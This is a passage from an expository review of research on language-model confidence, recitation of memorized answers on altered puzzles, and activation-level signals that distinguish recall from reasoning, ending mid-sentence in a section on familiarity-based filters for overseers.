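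To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which it strongly preferred its answer to declining and 25 on which the preference was weak. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference between the two groups' activations would not just separate right answers from wrong ones. Without steering, the model declined to answer 28.2% of new questions. Adding the difference to its activations lowered that rate to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%.

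The model was right on 59% of the questions it answered under low-confidence steering and 54% under high-confidence steering. For every 500 questions, switching from low to high would add about 150 right answers and 147 wrong ones. Steering therefore changed how often the model answered far more than how well it chose which questions to answer.

The experiment is good evidence that an internal signal controls whether the model answers, but calling that signal confidence goes slightly beyond the evidence. The steering direction was built from the model's preference for answering over declining, so it may partly encode that choice. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence away from declining and toward the real answers, but that shift is very close to the decision they want to explain.

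Other results from the study support the view that a model can act consistently on its confidence even when that confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. In all four models analyzed, confidence stated in words helped predict which questions a model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for the probability of its answer, but it predicted correctness less well than that probability did. In Gemma, activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, and the researchers found no further information about correctness that affected the model's decision to decline.

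### Phrases that shift confidence

The wording of a model's reasoning may also affect its confidence. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) had seven models reason through multiple-choice questions. They then added "So, the answer is" and measured the probability each model assigned to the option it chose. They used a regression to identify the phrases associated with high or low confidence.

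Surprisingly, some sequences that sound hesitant, such as "options hmm" and "answer wait let", were associated with higher confidence, and "let check" and "make mistake" with lower confidence. An overseer who treats every "hmm" as a sign of doubt could therefore misread the model.

To test whether the phrases cause the confidence, the researchers told models to avoid the five phrases that best predicted it. They measured the effect by calibration error, which is calculated by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The error fell from 0.33 to 0.21 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.29 to 0.13 in Phi-4 mini, but did not change in GPT-oss.

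Telling models to use the same phrases reduced the calibration error in five of the seven models, although it should have made their overconfidence worse. In Phi-4 mini, the error fell to 0.13 while accuracy fell from 66% to 25%. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so it was at most 38% after the instruction. It had probably been above 90% before, since the model was overconfident. So the phrases that accompanied high confidence in ordinary reasoning seem to have accompanied a large drop in confidence when the model was told to use them.

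## What models do when a familiar problem has been changed

Nearly every model has seen the famous puzzles, so a model that solves one may have worked out the answer or repeated the published solution. Researchers can often tell which by changing one condition so that the published answer becomes wrong. If the model still gives that answer, it was probably reciting. This method applies one half of the working test of understanding, which is that an answer should change when the relevant facts do.

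### A game show in which switching loses

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant tries to win a car hidden behind one of three doors. The other two doors hide animals. After the contestant picks a door, the host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the remaining doors to reveal an animal and offers to let the contestant switch to the other closed door. The contestant should accept, because the car is behind the first door one time in three and behind the other closed door two times in three.

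*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) changes what the contestant wants in the Monty Hall problem. Both animals are now sheep, and one is a "golden sheep" whose billionaire owner would pay a great deal to get it back. The contestant can recognize this sheep, but the host does not know that it is special. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another door with a sheep behind it, choosing at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary sheep. The question is whether the contestant should switch to get the golden one.

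| First door hides | Probability | Chance that the host then reveals the ordinary sheep | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The products add up to 1/2, so the chance that the golden sheep is behind the first door is (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3, and the contestant should stay. *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) reaches the same answer using Bayes' theorem.

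Several models answered "switch". Most of the usual argument for switching is still correct, because the other closed door hides the car with a probability of 2/3. A model that repeats the argument goes wrong only at the last step, where it directs the contestant to the car instead of the sheep. Avena and colleagues do not say how many models made this error, and one problem is not enough to establish how common it is.

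### Small changes to famous puzzles

Larger collections of altered puzzles appeared in 2025. Newer models have replaced all the ones these studies tested, so the scores are better evidence of how the failure works than of how common it is today.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known logic puzzles and gave them to eleven models. OpenAI's o3 did best, with 60% correct. GPT-4o got 30%, and five small open models got between 22% and 50%.

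In one puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose at random whether to walk clockwise or anticlockwise, and the chance that two of them collide is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they cannot collide, but models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still answered 3/4. In another puzzle, a condemned man can choose a room of lions that have not eaten for three years, which is safe because the lions are dead. The variant changes three years to three days, but models still wrote that the lions would be dead or harmless.

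Mukhopadhyay and colleagues state that the models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles and that people did much better on the variants, but they give no scores for either claim. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed 97 well-known puzzles just enough to make each answer obvious, and called the results unpuzzles. They do report scores on the originals.

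In one original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The task is to determine whether all the chameleons can end up the same color. They can't, because each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, which shifts all three remainders after division by 3 by the same amount. The remainders start out different (1, 0 and 2), so they stay different. If all the chameleons were one color, the other two counts would both be zero and have the same remainder. The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple one can now meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon.

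OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes to the unpuzzle, but it did so by rebuilding the argument about remainders and finding that the argument no longer ruled out a single color. It never described the 15 meetings. A test that scores only final answers would miss this recitation.

| Model | Original puzzles correct | Unpuzzles correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 20% |
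| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 49% |
| o1 | 87% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 88% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 63% |
| o3 | 88% | 74% |

In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found even larger drops on RoR-Bench, their Chinese collection of mostly primary-school problems. It has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with images. In one original, two cars leave cities 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). In the variant, they drive away from each other and never meet. On the text problems, o1 fell from 86% to 30% and DeepSeek R1 from 86% to 23%. The average drop across all models was 52 percentage points.

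The models did especially badly on 32 text variants that have no solution, with none scoring above 15%. Because questions usually have answers, these variants may exaggerate the problem, but only slightly. Leaving them out would raise o1's overall score on the variants from 30% to about 34%.

### Whether memory of the original is to blame

A model could fail an altered puzzle because the new one is hard, without having memorized the original. To test this, Malek and colleagues gave 64 of the unpuzzles a new setting but kept the logic. In one, the chameleons became football fans, with 31 for Spurs, 31 for Arsenal and 49 for Chelsea. When fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team.

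| Model | Original | Unpuzzle | Same logic, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this comparison did better in the new setting, by 5 to 19 points, so the resemblance to a famous puzzle caused some of the errors. If it had caused all of them, the models should have solved nearly all the reworded problems, since the answers were meant to be obvious, but o1 still failed 41%. Some of those failures may come from unclear questions. Two of the tested models reworded the problems, although people then checked the results.

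Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, measured memorization more directly. They collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, and the usual explanation is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation. Nine models averaged 85% on the original riddles and 51% on the altered ones.

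The researchers then gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in reproduction accuracy multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the original and by 0.76 for the altered version. Such an increase would change a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 59% for the original and 43% for the altered version.

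Reproducing a riddle is recollection, not just familiarity. Here recollection made wrong answers more likely, but it does not have to. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet on the altered versions Opus scored about 30% and Gemini about 91%. An overseer who knew only that both models had memorized the riddles could not have predicted this difference.

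### Conditions that a model registers and then overrides

A model might give the stock answer because it overlooks the change. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found that models often take in the new condition and then override it. They wrote 84 altered competition mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A separate language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judged whether it reflected the stated conditions. This gives a second measure of accuracy:

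Accuracy after registering = correct answers that registered the conditions ÷ all answers that registered the conditions

These are some of the results on the puzzles.

| Model | Registered the conditions | Accuracy after registering | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 84% | 74% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 96% | 38% | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 89% | 80% | 73% |
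| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 80% | 66% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 94% | 70% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 94% | 69% | 66% |

With reasoning on, Qwen registered the conditions more often but gave far fewer correct answers. About 59% of its responses registered the conditions but reached a wrong answer, compared with 22% with reasoning off.

In one altered version of the puzzle about rabbits multiplying along the Fibonacci sequence, the first pair was permanently infertile. A reasoning model rejected the literal reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and gave the usual sequence. Another problem included a statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

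Reasoning did not harm every model, as Gemini's scores show. The 80 puzzles also cover only ten basic ideas, so a few difficult ones could have a large effect on the results. Other studies found that reasoning helped. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' experiment, o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed and missed only three that GPT-4o solved, although the two models differ in more than reasoning. Avena and colleagues found that reasoning generally helped on counterintuitive probability problems. Those problems often need calculation, while Jang and colleagues' altered puzzles need very little. When a puzzle needs little calculation, a long chain of reasoning may mostly give the model more chances to return to the stock solution. This would fit Jang and colleagues' finding that wrong responses drifted closer to the original solution as they went on.

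A model can also state a concept correctly and then misapply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to define concepts and then use them. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it said that the word did not rhyme. The researchers argue that a few exam questions can show whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A model may misunderstand them in other ways, so a good definition is weaker evidence that it can use the concept than it would be for a person. But completing a poem also requires finding a word that fits the meaning, so a model can fail without misunderstanding the rhyme scheme.

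### Typing errors, ambiguity and selection

A helpful assistant should sometimes correct a user's mistake. Someone who asks when two cars driving away from each other will meet has probably mistyped the question. One model that failed the ants puzzle wrote that it was reading "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction", a sensible guess about what a user meant.

Yan and colleagues tested this explanation by assuring models that the problems were correct and telling them to follow the literal wording. On the altered text problems, this recovered an average of only about 5 of the 52 points lost. o1's score rose from 30% to 41%, while the score of Tencent's Hunyuan Turbo-S fell slightly. The instruction could also make models too literal. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 82% to 44%, and when asked whether a game was fair, models sometimes questioned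 the definition of fairness instead of answering.

Jang and colleagues found a similar partial improvement. Without hints, Qwen3-32B solved 73% of the original problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 30% of the altered ones. Adding hints that the text contained no errors and that the model should follow it raised the score on the altered problems to between 36 and 43%.

These experiments may underestimate how often models think they are correcting a mistake, because a model can ignore the guarantee as easily as it ignores the altered condition. Yan and colleagues also showed models the original problem and its solution next to the variant, along with the guarantee. o1's score rose to 49%, so it still failed about half the variants even when it could compare them with the originals. Mistaking the change for a typing error probably explains some of the failures but not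 most of them.

Ambiguity is harder to rule out. In one variant by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without wetting its fur or using a bridge. The expected answer is that the dog is bald, which is at least as much of a trick as the usual answer, that the river is frozen. In the lion variant, the expected answer is the room with the fire, because the fire is in a fireplace, but the text describes the room as full of raging fires. The models wrongly said that the lions would be dead after three days, but their choice of room is harder to fault.

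Ambiguity can also affect the probability problems. In one by Avena and colleagues, a thief takes two plants at random from 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and Bob sees that one of the two is a petunia. The task is to find the chance that both are petunias. If Bob saw one particular plant, the other is equally likely to be any of the remaining 50 petunias or 50 orchids, so the chance is 1/2, which is the expected answer. If he learned only that at least one was a petunia, the chance is 1/3. A model that answers 1/3 may be repeating the solution to a similar old puzzle about a family with two children, or it may have interpreted the sentence in the second way.

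The researchers tried to limit the problem. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 open-ended variants to narrow the possible answers. Yan and colleagues required every variant to have only one reasonable answer and had moderators check this. Fascendini and colleagues accepted unintended answers that made logical sense, and all nine models still did worse on the altered riddles. But asking "How is this possible?" about an ordinary event suggests there is a trick, so some questions may still have encouraged the models to look for one.

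The choice of puzzles could also exaggerate the failure. Yan and colleagues deliberately chose originals that leading models could solve, which widens the gap between scores on the originals and the variants but cannot explain why DeepSeek R1 solved only 23% of the variants. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried out wordings on the models they were testing, so the models' failures may have influenced which wordings they kept. Fascendini and colleagues took their riddles from the internet and made the same kind of change to each, which gave them less opportunity to select for failures. None of the collections is a random sample of what people ask chatbots, so their failure rates do not apply to ordinary use.

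### Similar errors in people

A familiar method can mislead people as well. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, and Abraham Luchins published the classic demonstration in 1942. He asked people to measure out water using three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 units by filling the 127-unit jar, then pouring from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). After several problems with this solution, most people used it again to get 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3, although 23 − 3 is enough. Many then failed to get 25 units from jars of 28, 76 and 3, where the practised method gives 42 and the shorter method (28 − 3) is needed.

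People also overlook changed facts. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described this error, known as the Moses illusion, in 1981. Many people still make the mistake even when warned that some questions contain errors, much as the guarantee from Yan and colleagues only partly helped the models. The illusion is weaker when the wrong name has less in common with Noah.

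Fascendini and colleagues also gave their riddles to 100 adults, who solved 51% of the originals and 81% of the altered versions, the opposite pattern from the models. But the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the experiment shows that the altered riddles are easy for people who are new to them, not that people resist a solution they have memorized. For a closer comparison, researchers could teach people the originals first and then test them on the altered versions.

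### How much of the failure remained in 2026

Fascendini and colleagues tested several models newer than any in the 2025 studies, and most still did poorly on the altered riddles. The table includes an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for comparison.

| Model | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 62% |
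| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 91% |

The researchers ran all the models without extended reasoning, so the scores may not apply when reasoning is switched on. A stronger model is not always less prone to recitation, since Haiku, the smaller of the two Claude models, solved twice as many altered riddles as Opus.

In June 2026, Avena and colleagues reported results for eight pairs of models or settings, each with one that used reasoning and one that didn't. The average score was 0.96 on 50 textbook probability problems and 0.59 on 20 counterintuitive ones. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking scored highest on the counterintuitive problems, at 0.84. The lower average can't be taken as a measure of recitation, because some of those problems are also harder to calculate.

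The models were nearly perfect on most of the classic paradoxes, but their scores fell by over 20% on average when the problems were disguised. Apart from cases such as the golden sheep, the disguises kept the same underlying problem, so this comparison mainly tests whether models can handle new wording. Stronger models sometimes recognized the original paradox anyway, so the scores may understate how much the models relied on familiar wording.

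*Puzzling-Bench* (November 2026), a collection of puzzles written by people, tested nine models, including newer ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. All nine solved an old riddle whose answer is the letter E, but none solved a riddle about something that is gone before you know it yet goes on and on. These puzzles are in their original form, so a correct answer could come from memory or reasoning. Testing the newer models on the altered riddles, with reasoning on and off, would show how much they still rely on memorized answers.

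## Telling recall from reasoning inside the model

Changing a problem can reveal that a model is reciting a memorized answer, but an overseer usually has only the original question and one answer. A correct answer doesn't show whether the model worked it out or recalled it. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), for example, models sometimes solved grade-school math problems without writing any reasoning. They may have calculated the answers internally or remembered them. Researchers have therefore looked in models' activations for signs that distinguish reasoning from recall.

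### A direction from two kinds of question

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave four small open models questions that call for reasoning, such as math word problems, and questions that call for stored facts. They also had GPT-4o read a broad set of exam questions and score how much reasoning each one needed. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, before the model began its answer, and subtracted one average from the other:

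r = average activations on reasoning questions − average activations on factual-recall questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built their correctness direction the same way, but from right and wrong answers. Hong and colleagues then changed a question's activations h by adding a multiple of r or by removing the part of h that lies along it:

Adding: h_new = h + αr

Removing: h_new = h − (h · r̂) r̂

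Here α sets the strength and r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If r is (2, 0) and a question's activations are (2, 5), adding half of r gives (3, 5), and removing r's direction gives (0, 5).

To measure the effect on accuracy, the researchers used a positive α for reasoning questions and a negative one for recall questions.

| Questions | Pushed toward | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, reasoning | reasoning | 24.2% → 33.5% | 29.2% → 44.7% |
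| Math word problems | reasoning | 49.0% → 53.1% | 61.9% → 63.5% |
| Math word problems, several languages | reasoning | 28.5% → 34.6% | 45.8% → 47.0% |
| Exam questions, recall | recall | 41.1% → 48.3% | 37.5% → 50.1% |
| PopQA facts | recall | 33.4% → 35.6% | 29.2% → 30.3% |
| Chinese humanities exams | recall | 45.2% → 47.4% | 52.1% → 52.1% |

Across all four models, accuracy rose in 22 of 24 comparisons and stayed the same in the other two, for an average gain of about 4 percentage points. The direction therefore seems to affect how well the models answer. But the researchers had to know the type of question to choose the sign of the push, and they tuned its strength on validation questions. The main results also don't include a comparison with random directions, a check that Ferrando and colleagues ran on their entity features.

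Hong and colleagues also found 184 exam questions that Llama had answered wrongly and whose activations lay on the opposite side from GPT-4o's label. In one, the model reasoned that a sound wave with four times the frequency travels at a quarter of the speed. Pushing the activations toward recall produced the correct answer, that the speed does not change. Pushing each question's activations to the side GPT-4o had assigned corrected 21% of the 184 answers. Accuracy could only rise, because every answer had been wrong. Most questions in this set have ten options, so random guesses would have corrected about a tenth of them.

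### The kind of question or the process

The two groups of questions also differ in subject, wording and format, so the direction may reflect the kind of question rather than how the model produced the answer. GPT-4o scored the exam questions from their text alone, so it would give "What is 17 × 24?" the same score whether the model being tested calculates the product or has memorized it. Position along the direction correlated strongly with GPT-4o's scores (0.84 in Llama and 0.75 in Mistral), but this shows only that the direction tracks something in the question's text.

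Hong and colleagues reply that one direction separates the groups across several subjects, in English and Chinese, and in multiple-choice and open questions. The direction is therefore unlikely to be simply detecting Chinese text or answer options. But it could still be detecting the form of calculation questions, which is similar in any language because most of them state several quantities and ask for another.

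Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, measured how well text alone distinguishes math problems from factual questions. In the small model Qwen3-0.6B, a direction built by the same subtraction separated 200 math problems from 200 factual questions with an AUROC of 1.00. A classifier that used only the words in the questions reached 0.991. In an earlier comparison that did not match question lengths, length alone reached 0.994.

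GSM-Symbolic provides a better reply to the objection. It takes 100 word problems from GSM8K and generates 50 versions of each, changing the numbers and other details but keeping the subject and format. When Hong and colleagues pushed models away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on the new versions than on GSM8K, and a slight push raised accuracy on GSM8K. This would be expected if the models had memorized some of the original problems and could fall back on recall. However, Hong and colleagues did not check which problems each model had memorized. The new versions may also be harder, in which case almost any disturbance could lower accuracy more on them.

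### The same problem, memorized by one model only

A decisive test would keep the problem the same and vary whether the model has memorized it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | memorized | not memorized |
| Problem 2 | not memorized | memorized |

Both models should answer both problems correctly, since otherwise the signal might reflect whether the answer is correct rather than whether it was recalled. Each model also needs its own direction, because activations are not directly comparable across models. If the signal indicated recall in the two memorized cases and reasoning in the other two, neither the wording of the problems nor a general difference between the models could explain the result.

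Researchers can already find suitable problems. When Fascendini and colleagues ran a completion test on riddles, all nine models completed "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears", and none completed certain others. The riddles that only some models can complete are useful here. The models in *Hubble* (2025) would allow even tighter control because they include both standard models and counterparts trained on data with inserted test questions.

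The closest existing experiment, in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026), concerns MATH-500, a well-known set of math problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) had found that Qwen2.5 models could solve many of these problems after reading only part of the question, which suggests that the models had seen them in training. Yan and colleagues found no such sign of memorization in Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2 7B.

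Researchers studied a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with spurious rewards, which do not depend on sound reasoning and may even favor wrong answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 had risen anyway. They suspected that training had made memorized answers easier to retrieve, so they classified problems as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterward.

Restoring some of the original weights in layers 18 to 20 reduced accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 problems from 98% to 86%, and on leaked problems from a second set from 88% to 72%. Accuracy stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench, a newer set that the model had probably not seen. In another test, copying activations from the trained model into the original one recovered much of the gain in Qwen but very little in Llama.

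This supports the idea that Qwen retrieves some answers through a mechanism that Llama lacks for the same problems. But the two models differ in much besides memorization, and the comparison within Qwen is between different sets of problems. The definition of "leaked" also makes this result more likely, because undoing part of the training is likely to hurt performance on the problems where training had helped. When the researchers retested the original model, it already scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 problems, so it was able to solve many of them.

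The researchers also built a probe to flag memorized problems. It flagged 79 of 128 leaked problems, none of 230 problems from three newer tests, and 3 of 100 from a fourth. When they halved the activity of the neurons they had linked to retrieval, but only on flagged problems, the model lost 19 of its 128 correct answers, so it still solved about 60 of the 79 flagged problems. Either the intervention was too weak or the model could solve most of them without the memorized answers.

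### Whether the direction survives further training

Further training changes a model's activations, so a direction measured beforehand may stop working. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that someone else had trained on GSM8K by reinforcement learning. He or she need not have relied on accuracy alone to see a change, because the two directions can be compared directly:

Similarity = r̂_before · r̂_after

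A cosine similarity of 1 means the direction is unchanged, and 0 means the new direction is at right angles to the old one. The similarity averaged 0.453 across the layers, an angle of about 63 degrees, and fell as low as 0.17 in the middle of the network. A newly calculated direction still separated the two groups of questions with an AUROC of 1.00, so the trained model kept the distinction but represented it differently.

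Despite that result, the old direction may still have worked in the trained model. Nabi did not report how well it separated the questions there. Even within one model, directions found by two methods had similarities as low as about 0.73, yet both separated the groups almost perfectly. The public version may also have started from a somewhat different model, which would account for some of the change.

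Two months earlier, Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a different paper from the 2025 one, had proposed a training method called DiRL that keeps the direction fixed throughout. It averages the activations over each response and calls the response reasoning-aligned if the average points toward the reasoning side, and memorization-aligned otherwise. It then adjusts the reward:

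Reasoning-aligned: new reward = r + λν

Memorization-aligned: new reward = r − λν

In these formulas, r is the ordinary reward (1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one), and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. ν runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the response's update to the model would differ from the updates of reasoning-aligned responses. With λ at 1 and ν at 0.5, a correct response gets a reward of 1.5 if it is reasoning-aligned and 0.5 if it is not.

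Nabi writes that this design assumes stability without testing it directly, but Xia and colleagues tested it. By the end of training, the direction had turned by only 5.75 degrees in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 4.86 degrees in a 4-billion-parameter one. They also checked, as Nabi did not, whether the original direction still classified questions accurately after training. In the smaller model, its accuracy was 0.926 before training and 0.924 after.

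The two studies can both be right, because Xia and colleagues measured only the last layer, used larger models, and penalized them for moving far from their starting point, while Nabi found the largest changes in the middle layers. Anyone reusing a direction should therefore check it again after each round of training.

Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, DiRL raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 64.6% to 68.5% in the smaller model and from 77.4% to 83.0% in the larger one. It also beat two rival methods on GSM-Symbolic, which suggests that the gains do not come only from memorized problems. But none of the reduced versions the researchers tested used a random direction instead, so the gains do not establish what the direction represents.

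One result suggests that "memorization-aligned" is a misleading name. On the 2025 AIME competition problems, 60% of the smaller model's responses fell on the memorization side of the direction even after DiRL training, yet only about 7% of its answers were correct. The model therefore cannot have been retrieving a stored correct answer in most of those responses. It might have been repeating an unsuitable method from another problem, or the direction might be measuring something other than memorization.

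### Layers, heads and weights

Recall and reasoning might also depend on different parts of a model. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) disabled layers, attention heads and neurons that were more active on one kind of task than the other.

| Disabled components | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to recall | −15% | −2% |
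| Linked to reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, same number | −2% | −2% |

Psychologists look for the same pattern in patients with brain damage. The evidence in this study is limited. The researchers used 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts, so a 15% drop amounts to four or five prompts. The abstract mentions three families of models, but the methods describe experiments on only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

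The abstract also concludes that early and middle layers support recall while deeper ones support reasoning. But the layers that consistently favored reasoning were 1, 2 and 18 out of 28, so two of the three were early. The earlier objection also applies to these tasks, because a model can copy the answer to a reasoning question from the prompt. For example, one recall prompt asks for the capital of France, while its reasoning counterpart states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. The disabled components may therefore be ones that read supplied text.

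In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted parts of the weights without first labeling any questions. They estimated curvature, or how sharply the loss bends when the weights move in a given direction. Directions that many texts rely on have high curvature on average, while those that matter for only a few texts look nearly flat. They removed the flattest parts from three late layers of OLMo 2 7B and measured how much of the model's original performance remained.

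| Task | Performance remaining |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Math | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Math resembled recitation more than logic did. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorized some sums, or arithmetic may need precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Either way, a direction built from math problems is a doubtful guide to reasoning in general.

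Factual questions are also a poor substitute for memorized text, since models kept most of their ability to answer them after the edit. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly reserves "memorization" for nearly exact reproduction and warns against applying the term to every recalled fact. The edit barely reduced accuracy on facts linking countries to their largest cities, which are common in training text, but reduced accuracy on the chief executives of companies by 78%.

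### Two routes to Austin

A single answer can involve both recall and reasoning, although all these methods are meant to sort answers into one or the other. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it did correctly with "Austin". In their graph of the model's features, "Dallas" activated "Texas", which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also had a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that did not pass through "Texas", as one would expect if the two cities often appear together in training text.

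The researchers tested the two-step route by changing features inside Haiku. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but left the features for naming a capital largely intact, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left "Texas" active, but the model gave answers that were not capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a question about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin cannot produce that answer, so the two-step route must affect the output.

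The swap does not show how much the shortcut contributed to the original answer. Suppose the route through Texas adds 3 points to the score for "Austin", the shortcut adds 2, and "Austin" needs 1.5 to beat every other word. Blocking either route alone would leave the answer unchanged. A researcher who blocked them one at a time might conclude that neither mattered, although blocking both would change the answer. In such a case, the question of whether the model recalled or reasoned has no single correct answer.

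The longer route also involves recall, because the model must recall that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. It counts as reasoning because the model combines these facts. This matters in practice to an overseer because the longer route, unlike the shortcut from Dallas, can adapt when the question changes to Oakland.

### Familiarity in written reasoning

The reasoning a model writes before answering may also show how familiar a passage is to it. Hu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Leaks Membership*, gave models the beginning of a passage, encouraged them to recall whether they had seen it, and asked for the next word. The reasoning tended to be confident and read like recall when the passage was well known, and to be more hesitant and read like an attempt to infer the word when it was unfamiliar.

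To measure the difference, the researchers collected reasoning about 50 famous proverbs and 50 invented openings that gave little hint of what came next, such as "As is often said". A separate model converted each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers, and the researchers subtracted the part that reflected the wording of the passage. They then drew a line from the average for the proverbs to the average for the invented openings. Reasoning at the proverb end scores 1, reasoning at the other end scores 0, and reasoning a quarter of the way from the proverb end scores 0.75.

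Reasoning about passages from real books mostly fell between the two ends, but for older books that the models had probably seen, it tended toward the proverbs. Across four models, the score separated probably seen passages from unseen ones with an average AUROC of 0.75 for books and 0.69 for academic papers. Results ranged from 0.59 for GPT-5 mini on papers to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4 on books. Counting words such as "hmm" and "wait" did much worse, averaging 0.56 for books and 0.48 for papers.

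These scores are better than those from asking smaller models which passage they had seen. But the unseen passages all came from works published after May 2025, so part of the score may reflect differences between older and newer works, as with the original Wikipedia test. The researchers did not report a blind baseline. "Recall-like" also describes how the reasoning reads, and a model can write confidently about remembering a passage but get its next word wrong.

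## What goes wrong when an overseer trusts familiarity

An overseer who cannot tell how a model reached an answer may still be able to measure how familiar the query is to the model. A familiarity filter accepts the answer when the query looks familiar, and otherwise withholds the answer or sends the query elsewhere.

### Where familiarity controls a system

The simplest filter declines unfamiliar queries. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2 partly do this already through their features for known and unknown names, and an overseer could impose the same rule with a probe. A system can also answer familiar queries from memory and fetch documents for the rest, as Mallen and colleagues did, using a subject's popularity to estimate familiarity. A company that runs both a cheap and an expensive model can send unfamiliar queries to the expensive one, or to a person.

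Novelty detectors extend the idea from names to inputs of any kind. They warn an operator when an input differs from those the system normally handles. A simple version measures distance in the model's activations:

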